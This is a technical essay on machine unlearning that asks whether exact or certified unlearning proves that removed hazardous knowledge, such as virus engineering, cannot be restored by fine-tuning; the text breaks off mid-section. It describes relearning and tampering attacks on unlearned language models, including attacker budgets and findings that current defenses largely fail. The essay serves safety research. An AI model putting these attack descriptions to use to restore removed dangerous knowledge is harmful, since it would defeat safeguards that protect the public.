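# Whether exact and certified unlearning guarantees imply resistance to relearning

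## Equivalence to retraining and unrecoverability are different standards

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model. The model consists of an architecture and a long list of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm measures the model's errors on small batches of examples and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce those errors. Fine-tuning continues training from existing weights on a smaller dataset. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, and a short run takes very little compute compared with the original training.

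Suppose a developer has trained a language model on a large collection of documents, a few thousand of which concern the engineering of dangerous viruses. The developer deletes those documents, produces new weights, proves that the new model is equivalent to one trained from scratch by the same procedure on the remaining documents, and publishes the weights. The deleted documents are the forget set, the remaining documents are the retain set, and the model trained from scratch on the retain set is the retrained model. A biosecurity official might fear that someone could download the published weights and restore the model's knowledge of the topic with an afternoon of fine-tuning. The proof shows that the published model is equivalent to the retrained model, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to teach the retrained model the topic.

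### What the proof would have to show

Running the training procedure $A$ on the full training data $D$ produces the original model $A(D)$, and running it without the forget set $F$ produces the retrained model $A(D \setminus F)$. An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the original weights, the forget set and often the rest of the data, and returns new weights. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) defined unlearning as exact when the weights that $U$ returns have the same probability distribution as the retrained model's weights.

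Exact unlearning is defined in terms of distributions because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the batches vary, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that a difference between two models' weights therefore does not prove that they were trained on different data, and that models trained on different data need not differ. Exact unlearning is a property of a procedure across all its possible runs, so nobody can confirm it by examining the one file the developer published or by comparing that file with a single retrained model.

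Certified unlearning relaxes equality to closeness. For every set $B$ of possible weights, it requires

$$P[U(A(D),F,D)\in B]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D\setminus F)\in B]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits how far a probability can shift in proportion, while δ is a small flat allowance on top. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, and let $B$ contain all the weights with which the model correctly answers some particular question about viruses. If 20% of retraining runs end in $B$, then between 18.0% and 22.2% of unlearning runs do. With ε = 1 the same arithmetic allows anything from 7.3% to 54.5%, so a certificate with a large ε promises rather little. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning again, as Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), note.

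The additive term δ can matter even when it is small. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, describe δ as, conceptually, an upper bound on the probability that the ε bound fails. An algorithm that retrains without the deleted data with probability 0.999, and otherwise returns the original weights unchanged, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Someone worried about a single published model needs δ to be small enough to ignore, because that model could be the one returned unchanged.

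Weights can be numerically close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted example was used in training. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training example affects only its own weight. Training that starts from zero moves that weight if the example is present and leaves it at zero if not. If an unlearning method shrinks the weight to a tiny nonzero value, the result is very close to the retrained model, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was there. Their own method for linear models applies a Newton step, a correction computed from the slope and curvature of the training objective, which cancels most of the deleted example's contribution. They also add random noise to the objective at training time, which masks the small error that is left. The amount of noise relative to that error determines ε and δ.

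Proofs of this kind suit simple models. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the only known exact methods for neural networks retrain either everything or the affected parts, and that the ε and δ of faster approximate methods are generally unknown. The developer in the example would most plausibly have a proof because it had retrained.

### Definitions built for deletion requests

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015 in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted a system to run, after a deletion, as if the deleted data had never existed. Their motives included protecting privacy and removing both training data polluted by an attacker and stray entries that spoil recommendations. Their technique applies to learning algorithms that depend on the data only through a small number of sums. The system stores the sums, subtracts the deleted example's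 terms and recomputes the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day.

Later work focused on people who withdraw their data. Ginart and colleagues began with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million participants, telling researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used. Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining faster by dividing the data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model whose shard held it, and saved checkpoints shorten that retraining further. On a dataset of purchases, with eight deletion requests, the scheme was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch.

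Guo and colleagues took the ε and δ from differential privacy, a guarantee that a training procedure's output distribution hardly changes when any single record is added to or removed from the data. They wanted to defeat membership inference, an attack that tries to tell from a model whether a given record was in its training set. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2021) separates a guarantee on everything the algorithm stores from a weaker guarantee on its observable output. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the observable output has to include them, so agreement between two models' answers would not be enough. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) runs the unlearning algorithm on the retrained model too, with an empty deletion request, so that any noise the algorithm adds appears on both sides of the comparison. The motives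 were again legal: European and Californian privacy law, and a US Federal Trade Commission order that a company delete models derived from users' data as well as the data.

All these definitions protect whoever supplied the deleted data but little else, as the people who wrote them knew. Ginart and colleagues remark that even an operation that outputs the whole dataset in the clear could count as supporting deletion, as long as it leaves out the deleted record. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) uses the same feature to reduce the noise that a certificate needs, since unlearning must hide what the developer removed but not what remains. The remaining data may still teach a model a lot about a topic, so removing a set of examples is a narrower task than removing the topic. As *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues,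 2026) stresses, a retrained model can answer some questions about the forget set correctly because it generalizes from other data. In that case, a correctly unlearned model should answer them too.

### What "unrecoverable" means

Concern about relearning grew out of work on language models. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that models which had supposedly unlearned hazardous or copyrighted material produced it again after light fine-tuning on small, loosely related datasets such as public medical articles. The methods they attacked were approximate and had no proof of closeness to a retrained model, so the finding does not count against certified unlearning. But it led people to ask for a different standard, that unlearned material be unrecoverable. The problem has persisted, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, treats robustness against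 recovery attacks as a critical part of any evaluation.

Unrecoverability means that an attacker cannot easily restore removed knowledge by changing the weights. "Easily" has no precise meaning until someone specifies how much data and compute the attacker has and how much recovered knowledge counts as success.

Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model on part of the forget set or on related public text, but who lacks both the original model and the complete forget set. The attacker may have the weights or only access to a company's fine-tuning service. The restriction on data matters because an attacker who already has the answers can train on them, and success then shows only that the model can learn. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, address this by splitting a set of independent facts. The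 attacker fine-tunes on 628 of them and is tested on 157 others that can't be inferred from the 628. Accuracy above chance on those 157 then suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) gives the attacker unrestricted access to the weights and a compute budget of, for example, 500 fine-tuning steps. It excludes attackers who would use a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining (the long initial training run), since they could build their own model without safeguards. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) limits the attacker's compute to what a realistic user of a commercial language-model service could afford, and also denies access to any checkpoint from before or during unlearning. It argues that a method that fails against this weak an attacker is unlikely to hold against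 a stronger one. However, a model that withstands the weak attacker may still fail against a stronger one.

The success level is usually the model's accuracy on held-out questions after the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains that the rise in accuracy during the attack is a poor substitute because unlearning methods leave models with different starting accuracies. A model that goes from 25% to 45% gains more than one that goes from 40% to 50%, but the attacker ends up with a less accurate model.

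A complete claim of unrecoverability might then be that after any fine-tuning of at most 500 steps on the 628 facts, accuracy on the other 157 stays below 30%, where guessing would give 25%. This is hard to establish because the claim covers every such attack, while an experiment can try only some, and researchers have not agreed on which. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) reports that there was no standard way to evaluate tamper resistance, and that datasets, metrics and attack settings varied between studies. It tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, searching over the settings of each attack, and found that current defenses largely failed.

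### Relative and absolute resistance

The claim about the 157 facts is an example of absolute resistance. Let $s_a(w)$ be the accuracy on held-out questions after attack $a$ has altered the weights $w$. Absolute resistance means that, for every attack within the stated budget, the average of $s_a$ over unlearning runs stays below a fixed level $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[s_a(w_{\text{unlearned}})]\;<\;\tau .$$

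Relative resistance replaces the fixed level with the retrained model's result under the same attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[s_a(w_{\text{unlearned}})]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,[s_a(w_{\text{retrained}})].$$

A model can meet either the relative or the absolute standard while failing the other. Suppose that $\tau$ is 30%. If an attack brings both the unlearned and the retrained model to 60%, the unlearned model meets the relative standard on that attack but badly fails the absolute one. If the attack instead brings the retrained model to 26% and the unlearned model to 29%, the unlearned model meets the absolute standard but fails the relative one. Relative resistance implies absolute resistance only where the retrained model itself stays below $\tau$ under attack.

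Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one is still useful. Deeb and Roger object to evaluations that count the fine-tuning steps needed for relearning, because the count has no reliable baseline. If knowledge returns after 200 steps, it is unclear from the count alone whether the knowledge was hidden in the weights or the model learned it afresh. A model that never trained on the material provides a baseline. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses such a comparison to score robustness. A model scores 0 if it is no more robust than ordinary unlearning would make it, and 1 if it matches a model pretrained on data from which developers had removed the topic's documents. But a model can score 1 and still relearn quickly, if the model trained on filtered data also learns the material quickly.

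Using the retrained model as a baseline does not establish that it is safe, though it is easy to assume so. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal case as one in which fine-tuning a retrained model on harmless data does not bring back the forgotten content. This is a prediction about how retrained models behave, and it is not part of any definition of exact or certified unlearning.

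Deeb and Roger propose a condition for unlearning that does not refer to a retrained model. They consider a fact fully removed when the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero, meaning that the weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the answer been different. They restrict this to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Once such a fact is removed, an attacker with only the weights can do no better than toss a coin. Skills fit this condition less well, and Deeb and Roger considered WMDP, a widely used benchmark of hazardous knowledge, unsuitable in its original form partly because it contains skill-based questions. The official's worry about virus engineering probably involves both facts and skills.

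Her question about the developer's proof therefore has two readings. On the relative reading, she asks whether equivalence to retraining ensures that the published model is no easier to reteach than a retrained one. That depends on whether the two distributions of weights stay close after whatever fine-tuning the attacker applies. On the absolute reading, she asks whether equivalence ensures that reteaching stays hard. That depends on how fast a model that never trained on the forget set can learn the topic, given what it learned from the retain set.

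## What a guarantee on the weights proves about later fine-tuning

If the published weights and the retrained weights come from close distributions, applying the same fine-tuning to both keeps the distributions close, with the same ε and δ, whatever fine-tuning an attacker chooses. Differential privacy has the same property, called post-processing, which means that no computation on a private algorithm's output can make that output less private. This answers most of the official's question under its relative reading, and the proof is short.

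### Closeness survives fine-tuning

An attacker starts from the published weights $w$, some data $Z$, and random choices $r$ such as the order of the batches. The fine-tuned model is a function of these inputs, $T(w,Z,r)$. Fix the data and the random choices for a moment, so that the result depends only on $w$. Now take any set $C$ of fine-tuned weights, for example all those with which the model answers at least half of the held-out virus questions. Some starting weights lead into $C$ and others don't. Let $B$ be the set of those that do. The fine-tuned weights land in $C$ exactly when the starting weights lie in $B$, so

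$$P[T(w_{\text{unlearned}})\in C]=P[w_{\text{unlearned}}\in B]\le e^{\varepsilon}P[w_{\text{retrained}}\in B]+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}P[T(w_{\text{retrained}})\in C]+\delta .$$

The middle inequality is the certificate itself. It holds for every set of weights, including $B$, whatever its shape. Since the result holds for each value of $r$, it also holds on average over $r$. Swapping the two models gives the other half of the definition.

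Huang and Canonne (2023) prove in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* that if a certified unlearning algorithm stores nothing about the training data besides the model, its guarantee holds with the same ε and δ after any function, random or not, is applied to the model. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) use a stronger version of this result in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. Their method fine-tunes the original model on the retain set with clipped updates and added noise, and they show that each noisy step can bring the model's distribution closer to that of a model trained without the forget set. An attacker's fine-tuning may likewise bring the distributions of the unlearned and retrained models closer together, but it can't make them differ by more than ε and δ allow.

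The proof needs almost no assumptions about $T$. The attacker may run any number of steps and may inspect the weights before choosing the data, because that choice is then part of $T$. Trying nine kinds of tampering and keeping the most damaging result also counts as a single function of the weights. The attacker may even hold the forget set, because a certificate applies to each particular training set and forget set, which makes the deleted documents a fixed input that is the same on both sides of the comparison. The proof does assume that the attacker has no separate information about the training run that produced the published weights, such as a saved copy of the original model.

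With exact unlearning, ε and δ are zero and the inequalities become equalities. If $T$ returns the whole relearning curve (the accuracy after every fine-tuning step) instead of the final weights, the curves of the unlearned and retrained models have identical distributions. So even if the attacker fine-tunes on the deleted virus documents, the published model will, on average, learn them at the same speed as a model trained without them. The single model the developer publishes could still happen to relearn quickly, but a retrained model would be just as likely to do so.

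### How far accuracy can differ after an attack

For certified unlearning the two curves may differ, and the official would want to know by how much. Post-processing bounds the probability of each event, but her standard is about average accuracy. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) show how to get from the first to the second in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, a study of models that predict crystal properties.

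Let $Q$ be the distribution of the retrained model's weights and $P$ that of the unlearned model's weights. Let $h$ be any quantity that depends on the weights and always lies between 0 and some maximum $B$ (now a number, no longer a set), and let $\Phi$ be its average under $Q$. If $P$ and $Q$ are (ε, δ)-close, then

$$\max\{0,\;e^{-\varepsilon}(\Phi-\delta B),\;B-e^{\varepsilon}(B-\Phi)-\delta B\}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[h]$$

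$$\mathbb{E}_P[h]\;\le\;\min\{B,\;e^{\varepsilon}\Phi+\delta B,\;B-e^{-\varepsilon}(B-\Phi-\delta B)\}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the average of $h$ under $P$ is the integral of $P(h>t)$ from $t=0$ to $t=B$. For each $t$, the certificate guarantees that $P(h>t)$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}Q(h>t)+\delta$, so integrating over $t$ gives $e^{\varepsilon}\Phi+\delta B$, the first nontrivial upper bound. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives the first lower bound, and applying both arguments to $B-h$ gives the other two bounds.

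The bounds are also sharp, so no narrower interval can be proved from ε, δ, $B$ and $\Phi$ alone. Polat and colleagues show this with a quantity that takes only the values 0 and $B$. The certificate then reduces to four inequalities between two probabilities, and the values that satisfy them fill exactly the interval in the theorem. A computer-checked proof in the Lean language covers both the bounds and their sharpness.

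Polat and colleagues apply the theorem to a model's error on a deleted record and do not consider an attacker who fine-tunes the model after unlearning, so applying it to relearning is a further deduction. Let $h$ be the accuracy on held-out questions after $N$ steps of a given attack, averaged over the attack's random choices. Because $h$ depends only on the released weights and lies between 0 and 1, the theorem applies with $B=1$. Then $\Phi$ is the retrained model's average accuracy after the same $N$ steps.

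Suppose the attack brings the retrained model to 60% accuracy, and the certificate has ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The unlearned model's average accuracy can be at most the smaller of 1.649 × 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.999 and 1 − 0.607 × 0.39 = 0.763. It must be at least the larger of 0.607 × 0.59 = 0.358 and 1 − 1.649 × 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.331. It therefore lies between about 36% and 76%. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the range narrows to about 56% to 64%. With ε = 5 and the same δ, it widens to 0.4% to 99.7%, which is no constraint in practice.

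One can also ask for the largest possible gap, whatever the attack and whatever the retrained model's accuracy. The gap is widest where the two upper bounds meet, and there it equals

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

With negligible δ, the bound is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 46 points at ε = 1. A developer could quote this bound without running any attacks.

Evaluators often count the steps needed to reach some accuracy instead. That count has no upper limit, so the theorem applies only if the count is capped, for instance by recording 500 for any model that hasn't reached the target by step 500. If the retrained model takes 200 steps on average under that cap, a certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 guarantees that the unlearned model takes between 181 and 221 on average.

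These ranges are worst cases that use only the retrained model's average. They are widest when some retraining runs recover everything and others nothing. If every retrained model instead recovers to between 58% and 62%, and δ is zero, then every unlearned model does too, even with ε = 5, because an outcome that is impossible after retraining is also impossible after unlearning. A large ε is therefore less worrying when retraining gives consistent results, but it can still multiply the probability of rare outcomes. If one retrained model in a thousand recovered to more than 62%, then with ε = 5 as many as 15% of unlearned models could. Measuring how often retrained models do this would take thousands of retraining runs, which is impractical for a large language model.

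### The retrained model sets the level

Exact unlearning meets the definition of relative resistance because the two averages are equal. Certified unlearning with small ε and δ meets it up to a small margin, by which the unlearned model may be easier to reteach than the retrained one. If an attack brings the retrained model to 26%, a certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 limits the unlearned model to 28.7%. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the limit rises to 44%, so the margin is no longer small.

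The official releases only one model, so she may care more about the chance of a bad outcome than about the average. If one in ten retrained models would recover to above 80% under some attack, even a loose certificate with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 guarantees that between 5.5% and 17.5% of unlearned models would do the same.

The guarantee does not prove absolute resistance. The calculation takes the retrained model's 60% as given, and the proof holds however quickly that model learns. Unlearning can be exact whether the training procedure produces models that relearn the topic in ten steps or in ten million. A developer could prove absolute resistance by combining a certificate with separate knowledge of the retrained model, because accuracy stays below the threshold $\tau$ whenever $e^{\varepsilon}\Phi+\delta<\tau$. But the developer would need to know $\Phi$, or an upper limit on it, for every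 attack within the budget, which amounts to first establishing absolute resistance for the retrained model.

If the retrained model is easy to reteach, a tight certificate rules out absolute resistance. For example, if the retrained model recovers to 60%, a certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 implies that the unlearned model recovers to at least 56% on average. If the official's threshold is 30%, this proves that the published model fails her standard.

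Polat and colleagues give the general form of this ceiling. Suppose that a developer wants unlearning to raise a model's expected loss from the retrained model's $\Phi$ to a higher value $\tau$. With δ = 0, closeness to retraining requires

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\max\left\{\log\frac{\tau}{\Phi},\;\log\frac{B-\Phi}{B-\tau}\right\}.$$

In their example, raising a loss between 0 and 1 from 0.1 to 0.5 requires ε of at least log 5, or about 1.61. For relearning, the loss is the share of held-out questions that the model gets wrong after the attack. Cutting recovered accuracy from the retrained model's 60% to 30% raises this loss from 0.4 to 0.7 and requires ε of at least log 2, or about 0.69. Cutting it to 5% requires at least log 12, or about 2.48. A model much harder to reteach than the retrained one therefore can't have a tight certificate of closeness to it. This includes any model whose extra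 resistance comes from suppressing the topic during pretraining.

An unlearning method can easily raise the error on deleted records above what retraining without them would leave, as Polat and colleagues found when they tried several fast methods on 200 deletion requests. One method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to increase the error on the deleted record. It raised the median error on deleted records to 3.1 times the retrained level and made predictions on unrelated test crystals about 8% worse. Someone who wants the model to do badly on the deleted records may count the higher error there as success, but it fails the standard of equivalence to retraining.

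The limit on resistance to relearning depends on which model the certificate uses for comparison. Koloskova and colleagues require only that some "certifying algorithm" exists that never has the forget set and produces a model close to the unlearned one. A developer who wants both a certificate and resistance could therefore pass the unlearned model through a fixed procedure that makes fine-tuning harder, and use as the reference a retrained model that has gone through the same procedure. The procedure couldn't use the forget set, because the certifying algorithm doesn't have it. By the post-processing property, the two hardened models are at least as close as the two originals, so the certificate still holds, and both models may become more resistant. That resistance would come entirely from the hardening, so the developer would need evidence for it beyond the certificate.

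Relearning experiments can also use the same inequality to test a claimed certificate. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Langevin Unlearning* that the divergence between the unlearned and retrained distributions is directly related to how well the strongest possible adversary could tell the two apart. Fine-tuning a model and then testing it is one way to try to tell them apart. If an attack brings unlearned models to 90% on average and retrained models to 60%, then any certificate with δ = 0 and ε below log 4 (about 1.39) must be wrong. If the two recover equally, the experiment proves much less, since another attack might separate them.

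### Guarantees weaken as the forget set grows

All of these calculations assume a certificate for the whole forget set. Retraining provides one with ε = δ = 0, however many documents the developer deletes. But many guarantees cover only a single record, including the original definition of certified removal by Guo and colleagues. They also point out that differential privacy is enough for certified removal, so the developer of a differentially private model can leave it unchanged and truthfully report that any one record is gone.

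A biosecurity official rarely wants to remove just one record. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that removing a set of examples amounts to removing the behavior they represent if the set contains every training example of that behavior. For virus engineering, that set could contain thousands of documents.

To get from one record to $k$ records, imagine deleting them one at a time. Each deletion changes the probability of any event by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so after $k$ deletions the factor is at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Under pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record is therefore a guarantee of kε for $k$ records. A nonzero δ deteriorates faster, because each later factor multiplies the δ terms that have already built up. Huang and Canonne derive the same growth for an unlearning algorithm that handles $k$ requests in sequence, provided that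 it leaves the model unchanged when it receives an empty request:

$$\varepsilon'=k\varepsilon,\qquad \delta'=\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

The table applies these formulas to a guarantee of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 per record, for an attack that brings the retrained model to 60%.

| Records deleted | ε for the group | δ for the group | Possible average accuracy of the unlearned model |
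|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 56% to 64% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.00006 | 36% to 76% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00016 | 22% to 85% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.014 | 0.4% to 99.7% |
| 93 or more | 9.3 or more | above 1 | anything |

Any two distributions satisfy the inequality when δ is above 1, so the guarantee is meaningless for 93 or more records. To keep ε at 0.5 for 3,000 documents together, the developer would need an ε of about 0.00017 per document.

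*VaultGemma* (2025) allows the same calculation for a real language model, which Google trained from the start with differential privacy. The model has a billion weights and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a single sequence, if an attack brought the model retrained without it to 60%, the theorem would allow the same attack to bring VaultGemma to anywhere from 8% to 95%. By the formulas above, the guarantee rules nothing out once the forget set reaches 13 sequences, or roughly 13,000 tokens, about the length of one long article. An analysis designed for groups could give a tighter bound. But even a single document can exceed the unit of protection, because Google's pipeline could split it across sequences or sample it up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. Private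 training also made the model less useful, and Google compares its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Part of this weakening is slack in the proof, and part of it is unavoidable. Huang and Canonne settle the matter for convex problems, in which training has no misleading local optima, and for unlearning algorithms that store nothing about the training data besides the model. The number of deletable records is then at most on the order of

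$$\frac{n\,\varepsilon\,\alpha}{\sqrt{d\,\log(1/\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training records, $d$ the number of weights, and α the loss of accuracy that the developer will accept. They show both that an algorithm can reach this number and that, for some problems, none can exceed it. So deleting twice as many records at the same accuracy really does take about twice the ε. A model with a hundred times as many weights can forget only a tenth as many records. Neural networks are not convex problems, so the formula gives no precise number for them.

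Certificates that use the deleted data can go further. In Guo and colleagues' method for linear models, the bound on the leftover error grows in proportion to the number of records removed if the developer removes them one by one, and with the square of that number if it removes them as a batch. The developer keeps a running total of the error and retrains when the total exceeds what the noise can hide. On a scene-recognition task with about a million photographs, the developer could remove more than 10,000 images at ε = 1 before having to retrain, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. But the certificate covered only a linear classifier on top of a large network that other people had trained on public images, and the removals did not change anything that network had learned about the scenes.

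When the rest of the network had to be private too, accuracy fell further. To cover ten removals of house-number images, Guo and colleagues followed the kε rule and trained a network at a tenth of the intended ε. At a total ε of about 0.1, the fully private network classified 22.7% of the digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 71.2% when they made just the lower layers private and used their removal method on the last layer.

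A developer can also measure a group's influence directly instead of multiplying a single record's influence by the group's size. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) sets the noise according to how much the whole group shifted the weights at each training step. This works best for groups that the developer has named in advance, such as all the records from one person. For any other group, the method uses the triangle inequality to bound the group's shift by the sum of the individual shifts. That sum is a large overestimate if the records move the weights in different directions. Documents on a single topic plausibly move them in similar directions, so for those documents the sum may be close to the actual shift.

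Chien and colleagues train a model with noise and then continue noisy training on the remaining data. The divergence from retraining shrinks exponentially with the number of further steps. A larger forget set raises the initial divergence, but the number of extra steps needed grows only with the logarithm of that divergence. In principle, a developer can therefore still get a small ε for a large forget set by running more steps. However, the theory contains constants that the researchers could not determine, or could determine only loosely, for neural networks, so they tested the method on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

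It is doubtful how well any of this theory predicts the behavior of real forget sets. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) estimated group guarantees for forget sets that consistently took different numbers of steps to unlearn, but the estimates were the same for all of them. It concludes that the theory for groups is not yet sharp enough to capture what happens in practice.

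In the method of Koloskova and colleagues, the amount of noise needed depends on the limits placed on the weights and updates, not on the number of deleted records. One variant achieves this by making the result nearly independent of the starting weights. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) shows that this variant can't reliably produce a good model faster than retraining. Because the guarantee holds for any starting weights, running the procedure from random weights must give nearly the same result as running it from the original model. If the procedure reliably produces a good model from the original, it also produces one from random weights in the same number of steps, so retraining needs no more steps than unlearning.

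*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proves a related result for every certificate that holds regardless of how the original model was trained. Such a certificate must cover a training algorithm that behaves normally unless the data contain one particular extra record, in which case it returns a model with all its weights at zero. Someone could therefore add that record, give the all-zero model to the unlearning procedure, and ask it to delete the record along with the rest of the forget set. The output would have to be nearly indistinguishable from what the procedure produces when it starts from the real model. The procedure therefore makes no material use of the original training, and Gunn describes such methods as essentially retraining in disguise.

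## Approximate guarantees that fine-tuning or extra information can weaken

The post-processing proof covers guarantees on the distribution of the weights. Many unlearning papers offer other guarantees, such as a small distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, or similar answers from the two models. Fine-tuning can increase that distance, and two models that give identical answers can relearn at very different speeds. Even a guarantee on the distribution can fail if the attacker has more than the published weights, such as a copy of the model from before the deletion.

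### Distance between weights

Suppose that a developer proves that the unlearned weights $u$ lie within a small distance of the retrained weights $v$, where distance means the square root of the summed squared differences. At each step of fine-tuning, an attacker subtracts from the weights the gradient of some loss $f$ (its slope with respect to each weight), multiplied by a step size η. The loss is $L$-smooth if its gradient never changes too abruptly, so that $\|\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\|\le L\|u-v\|$ for any two sets of weights. Taking the same step from $u$ and from $v$ then gives

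$$\|(u-\eta\nabla f(u))-(v-\eta\nabla f(v))\|\;\le\;\|u-v\|+\eta\|\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\|\;\le\;(1+\eta L)\,\|u-v\|.$$

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used this inequality in *Train faster, generalize better* to study how much a single training example can change a model. After $N$ steps on the same batches, the gap between two models has grown by a factor of at most $(1+\eta L)^N$. With $\eta L=0.01$ and 500 steps, this factor is about 145, so two models that start 0.01 apart could end up to 1.45 apart.

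This is an upper bound, and the actual gap can be much smaller. The gap grows at the full rate only if, at every step, the loss curves downward between the two models as sharply as $L$ allows. Consider a model with one weight. If the loss is a hill, $f(w)=-Lw^2/2$, each step multiplies $w$ by $1+\eta L$, so two models move apart at the maximum rate. If the loss is a valley, $f(w)=Lw^2/2$, each step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta L$, and 500 steps shrink the gap to 0.7% of its original size.

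Hardt and colleagues prove the general version. If the loss is convex (it never curves downward) and η is at most $2/L$, the gap doesn't grow at all. If the loss is also μ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least μ, and η is at most $2/(L+\mu)$, then each step multiplies the gap by at most

$$1-\frac{\eta L\mu}{L+\mu}.$$

With $\eta L=0.01$ and μ a tenth of $L$, 500 steps reduce the gap to at most 63% of its original size. A distance guarantee is therefore fairly robust for a linear classifier whose loss has this shape. A language model's loss is not convex, and developers usually can't calculate $L$ for a modern network, so they couldn't work out the factor that replaces 145 for a language model. Koloskova and colleagues argue that methods that need $L$ are in effect limited to simpler models.

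A second difficulty is that the official cares about accuracy, and a small change in weights can change the answers a lot. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) gives the example of a model with two weights, $f(x)=abx$. Changing $b$ by 0.01 changes the output at $x=1$ by $0.01a$, which is negligible if $a=1$ but equals 10 if $a=1{,}000$.

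Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that neither closeness to a retrained model nor certified indistinguishability from one guarantees anything about behavior. This is true of closeness, but (ε, δ)-indistinguishability does limit how much the probability of any set of answers can differ. They also show that a certified model and a retrained one rely on visibly different parts of an image, but two retrained models might differ as much.

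### Turning a distance into a certificate

A developer who has a bound on the distance can convert it into a certificate by adding random noise before publication. Suppose that the unlearned and retrained weights are at most Δ apart, and that both receive independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight. Each model is now a random point in a round cloud, and the centers of the two clouds are at most Δ apart. If σ is much larger than Δ, the clouds overlap almost completely, and someone who sees one point can hardly tell which cloud it came from. For ε below 1, it is enough that

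$$\sigma\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

*Form and Function* (Stewart, 2026) uses this rule and allows for a distance bound that sometimes fails. If the bound fails with probability β, the certificate's δ becomes δ + β.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ has to be about 9.7 times Δ. Once the noise is in the published weights, fine-tuning may still increase the distance by a factor of 145, but it can't increase ε or δ. On the hill, for example, each step multiplies the distance between the centers and the width of both clouds by $1+\eta L$, so the clouds overlap exactly as much as before.

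The noise has to be in the file the attacker receives. In one of Neel and colleagues' methods, the developer adds noise only to the published copy and keeps a noiseless version as the starting point for later deletions. If that version leaked, it would have only a distance guarantee, and the growth calculation would apply again.

Independent noise on $d$ weights has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so it moves a larger model further. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, masking a gap of Δ means moving a model with a million weights by about 9,700Δ and one with a billion weights by about 306,000Δ. Koloskova and colleagues list this dependence on dimension as a limitation of their method.

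### Models with the same outputs can relearn at different speeds

Many evaluations of unlearning compare models' answers, because this is much easier than comparing distributions of weights. The model $f(x)=abx$ also shows why comparing answers reveals little about relearning. Its output is zero for every input both with weights $(a,b)=(1,0)$ and with weights $(0.1,0)$, so no set of test questions could distinguish the two models.

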